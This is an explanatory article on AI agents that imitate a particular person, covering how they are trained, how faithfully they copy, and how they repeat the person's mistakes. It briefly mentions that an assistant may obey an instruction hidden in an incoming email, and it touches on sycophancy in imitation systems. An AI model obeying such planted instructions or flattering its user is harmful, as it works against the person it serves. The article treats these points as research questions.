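# When an agent trained to imitate its principal should stop imitating and start helping

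## What is an agent trained to imitate its principal?

An agent trained to imitate its principal is a computer program that writes messages and makes decisions as one particular person would. That person is the principal, and the agent acts on their behalf. It learns from the principal's behavioural record, which consists of their past messages, documents, purchases and decisions. Most such agents run on a large language model, a system that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. The agent is also called a copy, or digital twin.

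The word "principal" comes from law and economics, where a principal gives a task to an agent, as a client does to a lawyer, and then lives with the result. This can go wrong because the agent has interests of its own. An agent trained only to imitate its principal can still act against the principal, even though imitation seems to remove the conflict of interests. The behavior it learns from includes the principal's mistakes, lapses and regretted habits, and a faithful copy can repeat them.

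The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes such an agent already in use. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal company communications. At first it helped him with drafts. He then let Circle's more than 1,000 employees talk to it, since he could not meet them all.

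In an invented example, Mara is a freelancer whose agent has learned from eight years of her mail, calendar and payments. It quotes for jobs, answers clients and manages her accounts. Much of what it has learned is useful, such as her rates and the tone she takes with each client. But Mara also quotes too few hours for jobs, sends angry replies late at night, and renews subscriptions she does not use. These habits appear regularly in the data, so an agent that imitates her accurately will repeat them.

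### Mimetic models and personalised agents

Before chatbots became common, *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defined a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from data on a specific individual and simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. Such a model generates new behaviour in response to whoever or whatever it meets. The paper's most developed example was chess, where researchers could use a moderate number of someone's games to train a model that imitated their play accurately enough to identify them.

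McIlroy-Young and colleagues define four roles. The target is the person the model simulates, the creator builds it, the operator uses it, and the interactor deals with it. Mara is both target and operator, her clients are the interactors, and the creator is probably a software company. The researchers treat a model of oneself as a separate case because copying one's own behaviour raises fewer worries about consent but more questions about disclosure and reputation. Such a model is attractive mainly because it can answer far more mail in its owner's style than the owner could.

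A personalised agent, by contrast, learns a user's preferences in order to serve them, without trying to be that user. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call personalisation a kind of mirror image of mimicry. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026), a technology commentator, hands a crowded inbox over to AI agents and foresees people excusing themselves because their agent failed to flag a message. Such an agent must predict what Siegler would want to see, but it doesn't need to write as Siegler writes. One product can do both jobs, but the difference matters when something goes wrong. A personalised agent that cancels one of Mara's unused subscriptions is doing ordinary service, whereas a copy of Mara that cancels it has made a departure, meaning an action that differs from what it predicts she would have done.

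Fidelity is how closely the agent's output matches what the principal would have written or chosen. It has at least two parts, which *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) separates into form (how someone would say something) and content (what they would say or do). Mara's agent might reproduce her greeting and sign-off exactly but accept a job she would have refused. Olteanu and colleagues also ask whether a simulation stays fixed or changes with its target, since a fixed one can become out of date. Mara's record spans eight years, so some of it reflects a time when she was less experienced.

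McIlroy-Young and colleagues had already noted that high fidelity can be a fault. A copy may adopt or amplify its target's biases and spread them at scale, as when someone prone to offensive remarks uses copies on several dating sites. The researchers also raised the opposite worry, that a model that writes more politely than its owner misrepresents that owner, and recipients might fairly call it deceptive. An agent that improves on Mara has to address both concerns.

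### Three ways to build a copy

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To make the model write like Mara, a developer can change either that text or the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities.

The method that takes the least effort is to put examples in the prompt. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, built copies of 710 people this way. Every copy used the same open model with a different "persona card", which held the person's age, sex, education and personality self-ratings, along with three excerpts of about 400 words from their recorded conversations. An instruction told the model to talk as the person talks in the excerpts. Because the model's weights don't change, a developer can make or discard such a copy in seconds, but the copy has only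 the information about the person that fits on the card.

Retrieval can draw on the agent's whole archive. Software first turns each old message or document into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. When a new request arrives, the software adds the few closest items to the prompt. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) did this with pages from people's search histories, placing the five best-matching passages before each question. If a client asks Mara for a brochure, her agent can look up her last brochure quote. But because the software selects items by their similarity to the client's message, it may miss the calendar entries showing that the brochure took twice the quoted time.

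Fine-tuning changes the weights. The published system closest to Mara's agent is an email assistant from Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*. They started from messages that a user had sent and had a language model write, for each one, the short instruction that might have produced it. They then trained the model to turn the instruction back into the user's actual email. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, who trained a model on one scientist's papers, writes out the standard loss for this kind of training:

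$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, for instance a request for a quote, and $y$ is the text the person wrote in response. Its $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token the person used, and the lower that probability, the larger the penalty. Training reduces the total penalty by adjusting only the personal weights, $\phi$, while the original model's weights, $\theta$, stay fixed.

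In experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, fewer than 100 emails were enough to train a convincing imitation, usually in under an hour. Fine-tuned models consistently beat off-the-shelf ones, even when those could retrieve old emails. Retrieval supplied personal facts but largely failed to reproduce the writer's style. These results concern messages, though, so an email that quoted too low a price in perfect Mara style would have scored well.

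Retraining a whole model for every customer would be expensive, so most systems train a small add-on, the low-rank adapter or LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. The adapter leaves a matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one shared model and load Mara's adapter when Mara's agent runs. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan et al., 2024) gave each user a private adapter of this kind, trained on that user's history. The paper lists one limitation of this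 approach as the adapter's use of the entire history, since a person's interests shift over time and can conflict.

It is unclear how much of a private adapter is specific to its user. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined adapters trained separately for different users. It found that 32 common directions of change, identified in one group of users, accounted for between 54% and 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, against under 1% for random directions. A system built on this finding, which keeps eight numbers per user and shares everything else, outperformed private adapters with 4.19 million numbers each on all six tasks tested. The tasks were narrow, such as tagging films and predicting ratings, so the result may not carry over to running someone's business. But it suggests that some of what looks like Mara in her copy could be what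 people in general write in such mail.

Other methods fall between prompting and fine-tuning. *Personality Latents* (2026) compresses up to 32 of a person's posts into 128 numbers, then expands these into 24 vectors that go in front of the prompt and work like a system prompt without words. The language model does not change. Fitting a new person takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

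### What imitating optimises and what helping optimises

All of these methods aim at the probability of what the person did. With fine-tuning one can say exactly what that implies. Let $p$ be the distribution of Mara's actual responses to some situation and $q$ the model's distribution. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, the entropy of Mara's behaviour, measures how variable she is, and training cannot change it. The second measures the gap between the model and Mara. It is never negative and reaches zero only when $q = p$. The best possible imitator therefore makes Mara's mistakes as often as she does.

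Suppose that a type of website job takes 30 hours, and that Mara has quoted 20 hours for it 80% of the time and 30 hours the other 20%. A model that gives these quotes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. A model with the probabilities reversed, which would usually quote correctly, has a loss of 1.33, so training moves the agent towards the underquote. The loss doesn't account for the ten unpaid hours, because it only compares the agent's words with Mara's.

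Helping has a different target. A helpful agent in situation $s$ would choose the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid s, a\,]$$

where $U$ stands for how well things go for the person. Mara's income and her free weekends would count towards $U$, as would her standing with clients and presumably some things she has never put into words. Nobody can read $U$ off her mail, and who should settle what belongs in it is a hard question in its own right.

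Imitating Mara and helping her usually call for the same action. She has kept a business going for eight years, so what she normally does is usually sensible, and it reflects knowledge of her clients that no general-purpose assistant has. In many matters the only standard is her own taste. If she signs off with "Cheers", then "Cheers" is correct. Her clients also rely on her being consistent from week to week. Imitation is more practical too, because the record of what she did already exists, whereas the consequences of a decision may take months to show and may never reach the agent. Fidelity is therefore a reasonable stand-in for helpfulness over a large range of work. It fails where Mara reliably goes wrong, because copying her more accurately there makes the agent less helpful.

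### The case for copies in "Guardian Angels"

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern Branwen, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for agents that copy their principals. Branwen, a writer with a very large personal archive, has founded a company to build them. These language models would take on a single user's personality, values and preferences instead of the general assistant character of ordinary chatbots. Branwen argues that making the agent as similar as possible to its principal would partly solve the old problem of agents having their own interests. The principal would decide what is worth doing, and the agents would need little supervision because they already share the principal's standards. Branwen also speculates that a settled identity would give an agent some protection against fraud. A general assistant may obey an instruction hidden in an incoming email, whereas an agent with a settled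 identity would treat it as just another email.

Branwen thinks prompting and retrieval are not enough. A context window, the text a model can take in at once, is too small for a lifetime of material, and a search misses whatever nobody thought to search for. Most importantly, a correction is lost when the session ends unless it changes the weights. Branwen therefore wants the agent to keep training on new text as it arrives, which is called dynamic evaluation and more than triples the usual running cost. *Guardian Angels* acknowledges that fine-tuning has a weakness too, because models often use a fact from training less well than the same fact in the prompt. To address this, Branwen would add commentary and self-generated questions and answers to the training text.

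Asking questions is central to the design. When the agent is unsure what its principal wants, it asks, trains on the answer, and should not need to ask the same question again. Branwen places this within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a human knows the goal and a machine has to learn it. Branwen also appeals to guarantees like those for DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches, and these corrections are added to the training data. The corrections matter because an agent trained only on old records will eventually reach a situation unlike any of them, where one error can lead to another. Branwen expects the agent to ask many questions early on and eventually a few hard ones a day, and thinks an agent that never asks should not be trusted.

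This is an improvement on training once from an archive, but it treats the principal as an oracle whose answers are right. If Mara's agent asks her at one in the morning whether to send the furious reply, she may well say yes, and the agent will then train on that answer. The agent also asks only when it is uncertain, and Mara underquotes so regularly that a good copy of her would have little reason to ask about it. An agent that can ask its principal questions therefore still needs a way to decide when to ask.

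*Guardian Angels* proposes an agent that goes beyond pure imitation, emulating the principal's outputs "but with higher quality". The ideal reaction is that the principal would have said this, only better. Some of the improvement comes from effort. Branwen mentions having an idea for a writing exercise but lacking the patience to carry it out, and a chatbot completed it. More effort would help Mara with her quotes, since a more patient Mara would look at her calendar before naming a number. It would do less for the late-night mail, where a more diligent imitator would write a longer and better-argued insult. To improve that reply, the agent needs some view of which parts of her behaviour Mara would stand by.

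Branwen requires that any such view come from the principal. Under the proposal's core principles, the agent must not steer the principal in any way that does not derive from the principal, and it should help the principal develop their own ideals. The suggested measures of success include how well the agent predicts the principal's text and how often the principal endorses what it produced. For Mara's quotes, these two measures can conflict. Branwen's prototype, under way in summer 2026, fine-tunes a model of under 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of chat logs, essays and comments. Branwen plans to tune it for the lowest loss on recent comments it has not seen. By that measure, a copy of Mara that quoted the full 30 hours would be making an error.

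## How closely can an agent copy a particular person?

Language models can imitate a person's writing well enough to fool some of that person's friends. They are much worse at predicting the same person's opinions, and most of the evidence on how well they predict decisions comes from studies of invented people. An agent that writes, answers and decides on someone's behalf needs all three abilities, and being good at one doesn't make it good at the others.

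### Predicting opinions

The best-known result comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues' *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and put each transcript in a language model's prompt. The model then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person. The reported accuracy of 85% is the share of answers the agents matched, divided by how consistently the participants gave the same answers when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of them scores 85%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* by Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gives the figure as 86% for agents given both interviews and surveys.

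Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, doubt that such figures prove much. Park's data are not public, so other researchers cannot check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered. The survey is also well known, and the models may have been trained on its results.

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. Its 2,058 American participants had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins built from those answers had scored about 72% on questions they had not seen, which was 88% of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. Peng's team invited the participants back for 19 new studies with preregistered measures, and 1,784 took part. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 with that person's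 earlier answers in its prompt, received the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

Accuracy in these studies means how close the twin came, as a share of the scale:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between twin and person}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

Even random answers can score well on this measure. If someone answers 4 on a seven-point scale, a random answer is on average 1.7 points away, for an average score of 0.71. Peng and colleagues therefore compared the twins with random answers and with the same model given less information about the person.

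| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between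 people.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. An agent can get a high correlation across questions just by knowing which questions most people answer high and which they answer low.

Wang and colleagues explain how a set of copies can look convincing without accurately representing any individual. If predictions have the right average, shuffling them at random among the participants keeps the average right but removes all information about individuals. When Wang and colleagues used Twin-2K-500 to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. Average effects may be enough for a market researcher, but Mara's agent needs accurate predictions about Mara.

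A stronger model might not help much. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and never got a correlation above 0.23. They also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome. It had the same 500 answers about each person, plus answers from up to 650 other participants to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the record, because hundreds of answers about personality and preferences do not determine how someone will answer an unrelated question.

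Mara's mail contains eight years of quotes, which are direct evidence of how she quotes, so her agent should predict her next routine quote far better than a survey twin predicts a new opinion. The twins' low correlations are a better guide to how well the agent will predict her when a client asks for something she has never dealt with.

### What the copy takes from the base model

When the record doesn't show how the person would answer a question, the copy answers anyway, and much of its answer comes from the base model, the general-purpose language model it is built on.

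Peng and colleagues list five distortions, most of which they tentatively trace to the base model. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's own answers than to those of the people they represented. When the twins' answers did differ from the model's, they relied heavily on demographics and so tended towards stereotypes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their opinions were skewed towards more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the participants expressed. Their answers were also too rational and too well informed, and were almost always correct on questions that had a right answer.

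The pull towards the typical answer shows up clearly in a larger comparison. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and gave a language model each one's profile, including their country and personal values. The model then answered 15 attitude questions as that person. The pattern they found can be written as two equations, one for the person and one for the model:

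$$y_i = f(x_i) + e_i \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_i \approx \tilde{f}(x_i) + \delta$$

Here $x_i$ is the profile, $f(x_i)$ is the average answer among people who share it, and $e_i$ is whatever makes this person's answer differ from that average. The model's answer contains its own version of the average, $\tilde{f}(x_i)$, and a general shift, $\delta$, that depends on the model, but almost nothing that corresponds to $e_i$.

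Among real people, the profile accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. In the synthetic answers, it produced variation equal to 62% of the human total with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the profile determines the model's answer much more than it determines the person's. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the individual's answers. Running the model repeatedly did not restore the differences between individuals, since its answers to the same question varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile.

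These were small, inexpensive models working from survey profiles, with none of the person's own writing. A copy with access to real correspondence has more information about the person. But the missing term, $e_i$, distinguishes Mara from other freelancers, and the purpose of a copy is to supply it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, describe another way the base model's own traits appear in an imitation. They call it capability intrusion, where the model uses a skill that the person it is playing lacks. In their example, a model playing a primary-school pupil solves a problem with formal algebra. They do not report how often this happens, but it is consistent with the excessive rationality of Peng's twins.

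Capability intrusion could correct Mara's low quotes if the base model estimates hours well. But the agent would be quoting correctly only because it had wrongly predicted what she would do, so the correct quote would not be a departure. Because the agent doesn't register any difference from her usual behaviour, it cannot tell her about one. On other tasks, the same base model may replace something she does well.

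### Copying style

A person's style is easier to copy than their opinions, since every message they have sent is an example of that style. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built copies of 12 people for *IMPersona* and tested them on 114 participants who knew the person being copied. Each participant chatted for three minutes with either a copy or the real person, then judged which it was.

The best copy passed as the real person in 44% of conversations. Shi and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the person's messages and adding a memory system that held summaries of the person's past conversations. The best copy without fine-tuning, a more capable Claude model with a sample chat and the same kind of memory in its prompt, passed in 25%. The real people passed in only 71% of their conversations, so participants sometimes doubted them too.

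Fine-tuning accounted for most of the copy's success. Without any memory system, the fine-tuned copy still passed as the real person in 42% of conversations. Memory raised its ratings on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7, but slightly lowered them on general topics, where the model sometimes forced in remembered details. Participants could reliably expose a copy by asking about current events or the person's surroundings at that moment.

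*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods more directly, using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. For each of 60 questions, seven of the volunteer's friends ranked six replies, one from the volunteer and five from different systems, by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The friends put the real reply first more often than any other. Five strangers who had seen only a basic profile of the volunteer preferred one system's replies to the real ones.

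Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval and stored memories helped most with opinions. Systems that combined fine-tuning with one of these did best overall. For example, when asked whether they felt more drawn to big cities or smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with fine-tuning alone replied in the volunteer's manner but took no side. It called the question tough, said that both had their appeal, and asked the other person the same thing. When it could also draw on stored memories, the fine-tuned model answered that small cities were too slow.

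This is one volunteer's archive, so the ranking of methods could differ for someone else. However, *REALTALK* (2025), which uses 21 days of real conversations, reports similar results. Fine-tuning on one speaker captured that speaker's style but left the content about as similar as before.

Sounding human is also easier than sounding like a particular person. Chakravorty used adapters trained on one scientist's papers to rewrite paragraphs that an AI had edited. Five AI judges rated the rewrites over 20% less machine-like than the edited versions. But a classifier trained to recognise the scientist's writing still gave near-even probabilities of 0.51 to 0.53, and measures such as sentence length and punctuation hardly moved towards the scientist's own. Like the strangers in Guo's study, the AI judges were unfamiliar with the author, so they could not detect what was missing.

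*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge who knows the target chats with two hidden players, the target and an impersonator, and has to say which is which. The target was the lead author. His system used retrieval without fine-tuning and drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years.

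In 7 of 10 rounds, judges chose the AI over a human friend who was imitating the real author. They chose the real author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from guessing, and with so few rounds only a very large difference would have been. Judges also struggled when only humans played, finding the right person in 17 of 30 rounds.

The judges' explanations, which are more useful than the scores, show that the system copied the author's phrases but not his way of handling disagreement. Five of the seven judges who mistook the AI for the author said they had relied on style. Others thought the style was overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. Some noticed that the AI did not behave as their friend would. One had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the author "would've pushed back". Another expected him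 to be more proactive. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to stay on topic, and sycophancy may also have contributed.

### Acting on traits and habits

To test an agent's decisions, researchers need to know what the right decisions would have been. Two benchmarks from October 2026 address this by using invented people whose traits are fixed in advance.

Huang and colleagues gave models profiles with hundreds of details, only one or a few of which mattered to the task. A profile might mention a vegan diet, and the model would then have to order a meal with no reminder of it. The tasks used surveys, chats, websites and desktop applications. Most of the scoring was based on what the model did, such as which dishes it ordered, rather than how it described itself. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in character on 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks. Current models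 can therefore usually act on a trait that someone has written down for them.

Models copy a person less dependably when the setting changes. Six OpenAI models faced 140 scenarios, each in four forms, including a survey and a desktop application. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed between 80% and 89% of the scenarios in each form but only 64% in all four. Some drop is expected, since four unrelated tests at those rates would all succeed about 52% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who tests an agent by interviewing it, because Astra failed 17 of the 119 scenarios it passed as a survey when they were presented in a desktop application. In the full benchmark, the median model's success on food preferences was 81% in surveys and 49% in chats, which included a partner who kept suggesting things that did not suit the persona.

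Mara's agent has to infer her traits from what she has done and work out when each one applies. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 114 invented users and 37,152 past sessions about food, finance, software and travel. It defines a habit as a default action together with the situations it covers, its exceptions, the period in which it holds, and whether the user ever accepted it.

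The evidence for a habit is scattered. In the cooking histories, a user might pick something from a list shown many sessions earlier, then choose it again three times. The same user acts differently in a similar situation, makes a single exception, and rejects a suggestion from the assistant. The model then gets a new request and four actions to choose from. All four are designed to satisfy the request, but the wrong ones might follow a habit the user has dropped, apply a habit to a situation it does not cover, or treat a suggestion as settled when the user never agreed to it.

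Guessing gives 25%. The best of eight memory systems averaged 33.6% across the four subjects, hardly better than a simple search of past sessions at 33.2%. Giving the model a compressed version of the whole history worked better, at 42.0%. These scores come from the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhang and colleagues also tested giving the relevant evidence directly to another model, Qwen3-235B.

| What Qwen3-235B received | Food | Finance | Software | Travel |
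|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Context from the best memory system | 43% | 22% | 26% | 41% |
| The relevant evidence | 58% | 43% | 39% | 56% |
| The habit and the required action | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Finding the right sessions is only part of the difficulty. The model still chose wrongly in 42% to 61% of cases when it was given all the relevant evidence. The same evidence was enough for two human reviewers, who worked independently and chose the same action in 93% to 100% of the cases where both saw a valid answer. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because that condition nearly revealed the answer.

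Neither model is among the strongest available. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 62.6% of the tasks in Huang's benchmark, well behind the leaders, so a better model might close some of the gap. Many of the questions are also deliberately hard and combine two or three habits. But the same problem arises in ordinary situations. Suppose Mara has waived her deposit three times, for two charities and an old friend, all in one quiet winter. A new charity writes in a busy June. An agent can retrieve all three emails and still not know whether she was being kind to charities, generous to people she trusted, or short of work.

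### When the agent does not know what the person would do

An agent can lack this knowledge for two reasons. Sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer, as seems to be true of many questions put to the survey twins. A better model wouldn't help then, so the agent has to get the information from Mara. At other times the record contains the answer but the agent fails to work it out, as in Zhang's tests. A stronger model could help with that, and so could a sentence from Mara saying that charities never pay a deposit, since models are much better at following a stated trait than at inferring one.

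Either way, the agent has no reliable prediction of what Mara would do, which is the first reason for it to stop imitating her. If it continues, the client receives the base model's guess about what someone like Mara would do, written in her voice. This reason for stopping doesn't require the agent to know Mara's interests better than she does.

The agent may fail to detect when it is guessing. The results from Suchecki and Florès suggest that running it several times and checking whether its answers agree would often not reveal this, because their models gave much the same answer each time and still copied the person poorly. Branwen proposes that the agent ask its principal whenever it is unsure, so his proposal needs a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement between repeated answers.

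Good style also makes the guess harder for other people to notice. When a reply is stiff and generic, readers may suspect that the writer doesn't know the matter well. Fine-tuning removes that clue without supplying the missing knowledge, as in the answer about big cities. Most of Mara's clients are closer to Guo's strangers than to the volunteer's friends. Even people close to her might miss a copy, since Shi and colleagues found that friends and siblings struggled to detect one if they seldom exchanged messages with the person. Mara would do better than any of them if she read carefully, but if she is skimming twenty drafts that all sound like her, she could easily approve a wrong price. None of these experiments had people review drafts written in their own voice, so we don't know how often that would happen.

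A developer can at least score wording and decisions separately. To test the decisions, the developer can hold back some of Mara's past jobs from training and check whether the agent predicts the price, the deadline and whether she took the work, ignoring how it phrases the reply. If the agent gets the phrasing right and the prices wrong, it can still draft her mail, but it should leave the price for her to fill in.

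## Which of a person's mistakes does a copy repeat, and can it tell them from preferences?

A copy repeats the mistakes its principal makes regularly, but it can leave out those that vary from one occasion to the next. It can't tell from behaviour alone which regular patterns are mistakes, because a habit the principal regrets and one they value can produce the same recorded behaviour.

At least five things shape Mara's quotes. One is preference, as when she charges charities less because she wants to. Another is noise, which is error that varies between occasions and averages out, such as a quote that is too high after a bad night. Systematic error goes in the same direction each time and does not average out, so if she always forgets to allow for revisions, all her quotes are too low. She may also lack information, as when she quotes for an online shop without knowing that the client has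 400 products to list. Finally, some old quotes suited circumstances that have since changed, such as those from when she could produce a newsletter in ten hours with a template service that no longer exists.

| Part of the behaviour | What a copy does with it |
|---|---|
| Preference | Keeps it, if the record has enough examples |
| Noise | Reproduces it or removes it, depending on how the copy picks its answers |
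| Systematic error | Keeps it |
| Missing information | Quotes as if the missing fact made no difference |
| Outdated circumstances | Keeps the old behaviour until newer examples outweigh it |

Mara and her agent can each lack information that the other has. The agent might be able to count the shop's products on its website, but the record contains no case of Mara doing so, and imitation gives the agent no reason to start. If a client told Mara by phone that money was tight and she cut the price, the record shows only a low price for that kind of job. A copy that charges the next client the same low price makes a mistake that Mara did not. The newsletter quotes are similar, since ten hours was correct at the time. Adding dates to the training examples lets the model learn that her behaviour changed, provided there are enough recent examples.

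### Noise and systematic error in Mara's quotes

Suppose that a certain kind of job takes 50 hours. Mara quotes 40 hours for it on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Her mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between her quote $Q$ and the hours needed, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-50)^2] = (40-50)^2 + 6^2 = 100 + 36 = 136$$

The 100 comes from systematic error and the 36 from noise. A copy that always quotes her average of 40 has an error of 100 against Mara's 136, so it does better by this measure. In hours, after taking square roots, the typical error falls only from 11.7 to 10, and every quote is now ten hours short. If Mara's quotes follow a bell curve, about one in twenty reaches 50 hours, but none of the copy's will. Training on more of her quotes would only make the copy's estimate of her average more precise.

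A copy removes noise only if it settles on one answer. If it draws its quotes at random from the spread it has learned, even a perfect imitator has an error of 136, the same as Mara's. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which changes the model's probabilities $q(y)$ before it picks an answer:

$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned in training. Near zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer.

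Lowering the temperature can make a copy repeat a mistake more often. Mara quotes 20 hours instead of 30 for the website job 80% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the copy underquotes 94% of the time, and near zero it always does, which raises its mean squared error from 80 to 100. A copy that quoted her average of 22 hours would have an error of 64, but many decisions, such as whether to send the angry reply, have no average. For these, a temperature near zero removes a mistake that is less common than the right answer but makes the copy always repeat one that is more common.

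### Equations that outperform the judges they imitate

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their judgment. Each psychologist had used 11 scores from a personality test to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted that person's ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit it.

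In 86% of comparisons, the equation agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated did. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the equations. When Goldberg fitted the equations on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of comparisons. His explanation was that people get tired, bored or distracted and rate identical cases differently, while an equation always gives the same answer to the same scores.

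A formula that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where the gain comes from:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, and $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. $R_s$ is how closely the judge follows their own weighted sum, and $G$ is how well that sum matches the best one. $C$ covers anything the judge picks up correctly that a weighted sum misses. Replacing the judge with their own weighted sum sets $R_s$ to 1 and removes the second term, which leaves an accuracy of $G R_e$.

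For Goldberg's typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. Perfect consistency raises the first term from 0.24 to 0.31, and dropping the second term subtracts about 0.05, so the net gain is about 0.03. $G$ does not change. If a psychologist gives one score too much weight, the equation does too, and Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that misconceptions shared by several judges remain in a model of them.

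Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one, with a correlation of 0.35. Modelling this average did not improve the result further, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

The pattern held in later reviews. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and models of those judgments had a correlation of 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when people were inconsistent, had little experience, or had no chance to learn the task. It was smaller when people had to find or infer the relevant facts for themselves. In those tasks, people seem to have used information the models lacked, much as Mara uses what clients tell her by phone.

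*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed only tasks close to real working conditions and left out studies that gave people feedback. Models did better than people in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the review did not find clear evidence that expertise explained the difference. After eight years in business, Mara is closer to the experts, so a copy of her may gain little from being more consistent than she is.

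It is less clear that the models captured the judges' expertise. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared models of judges with formulas that gave the same facts random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction. Better test scores, for example, had to predict better grades. He also tried weighting every fact equally.

| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
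|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
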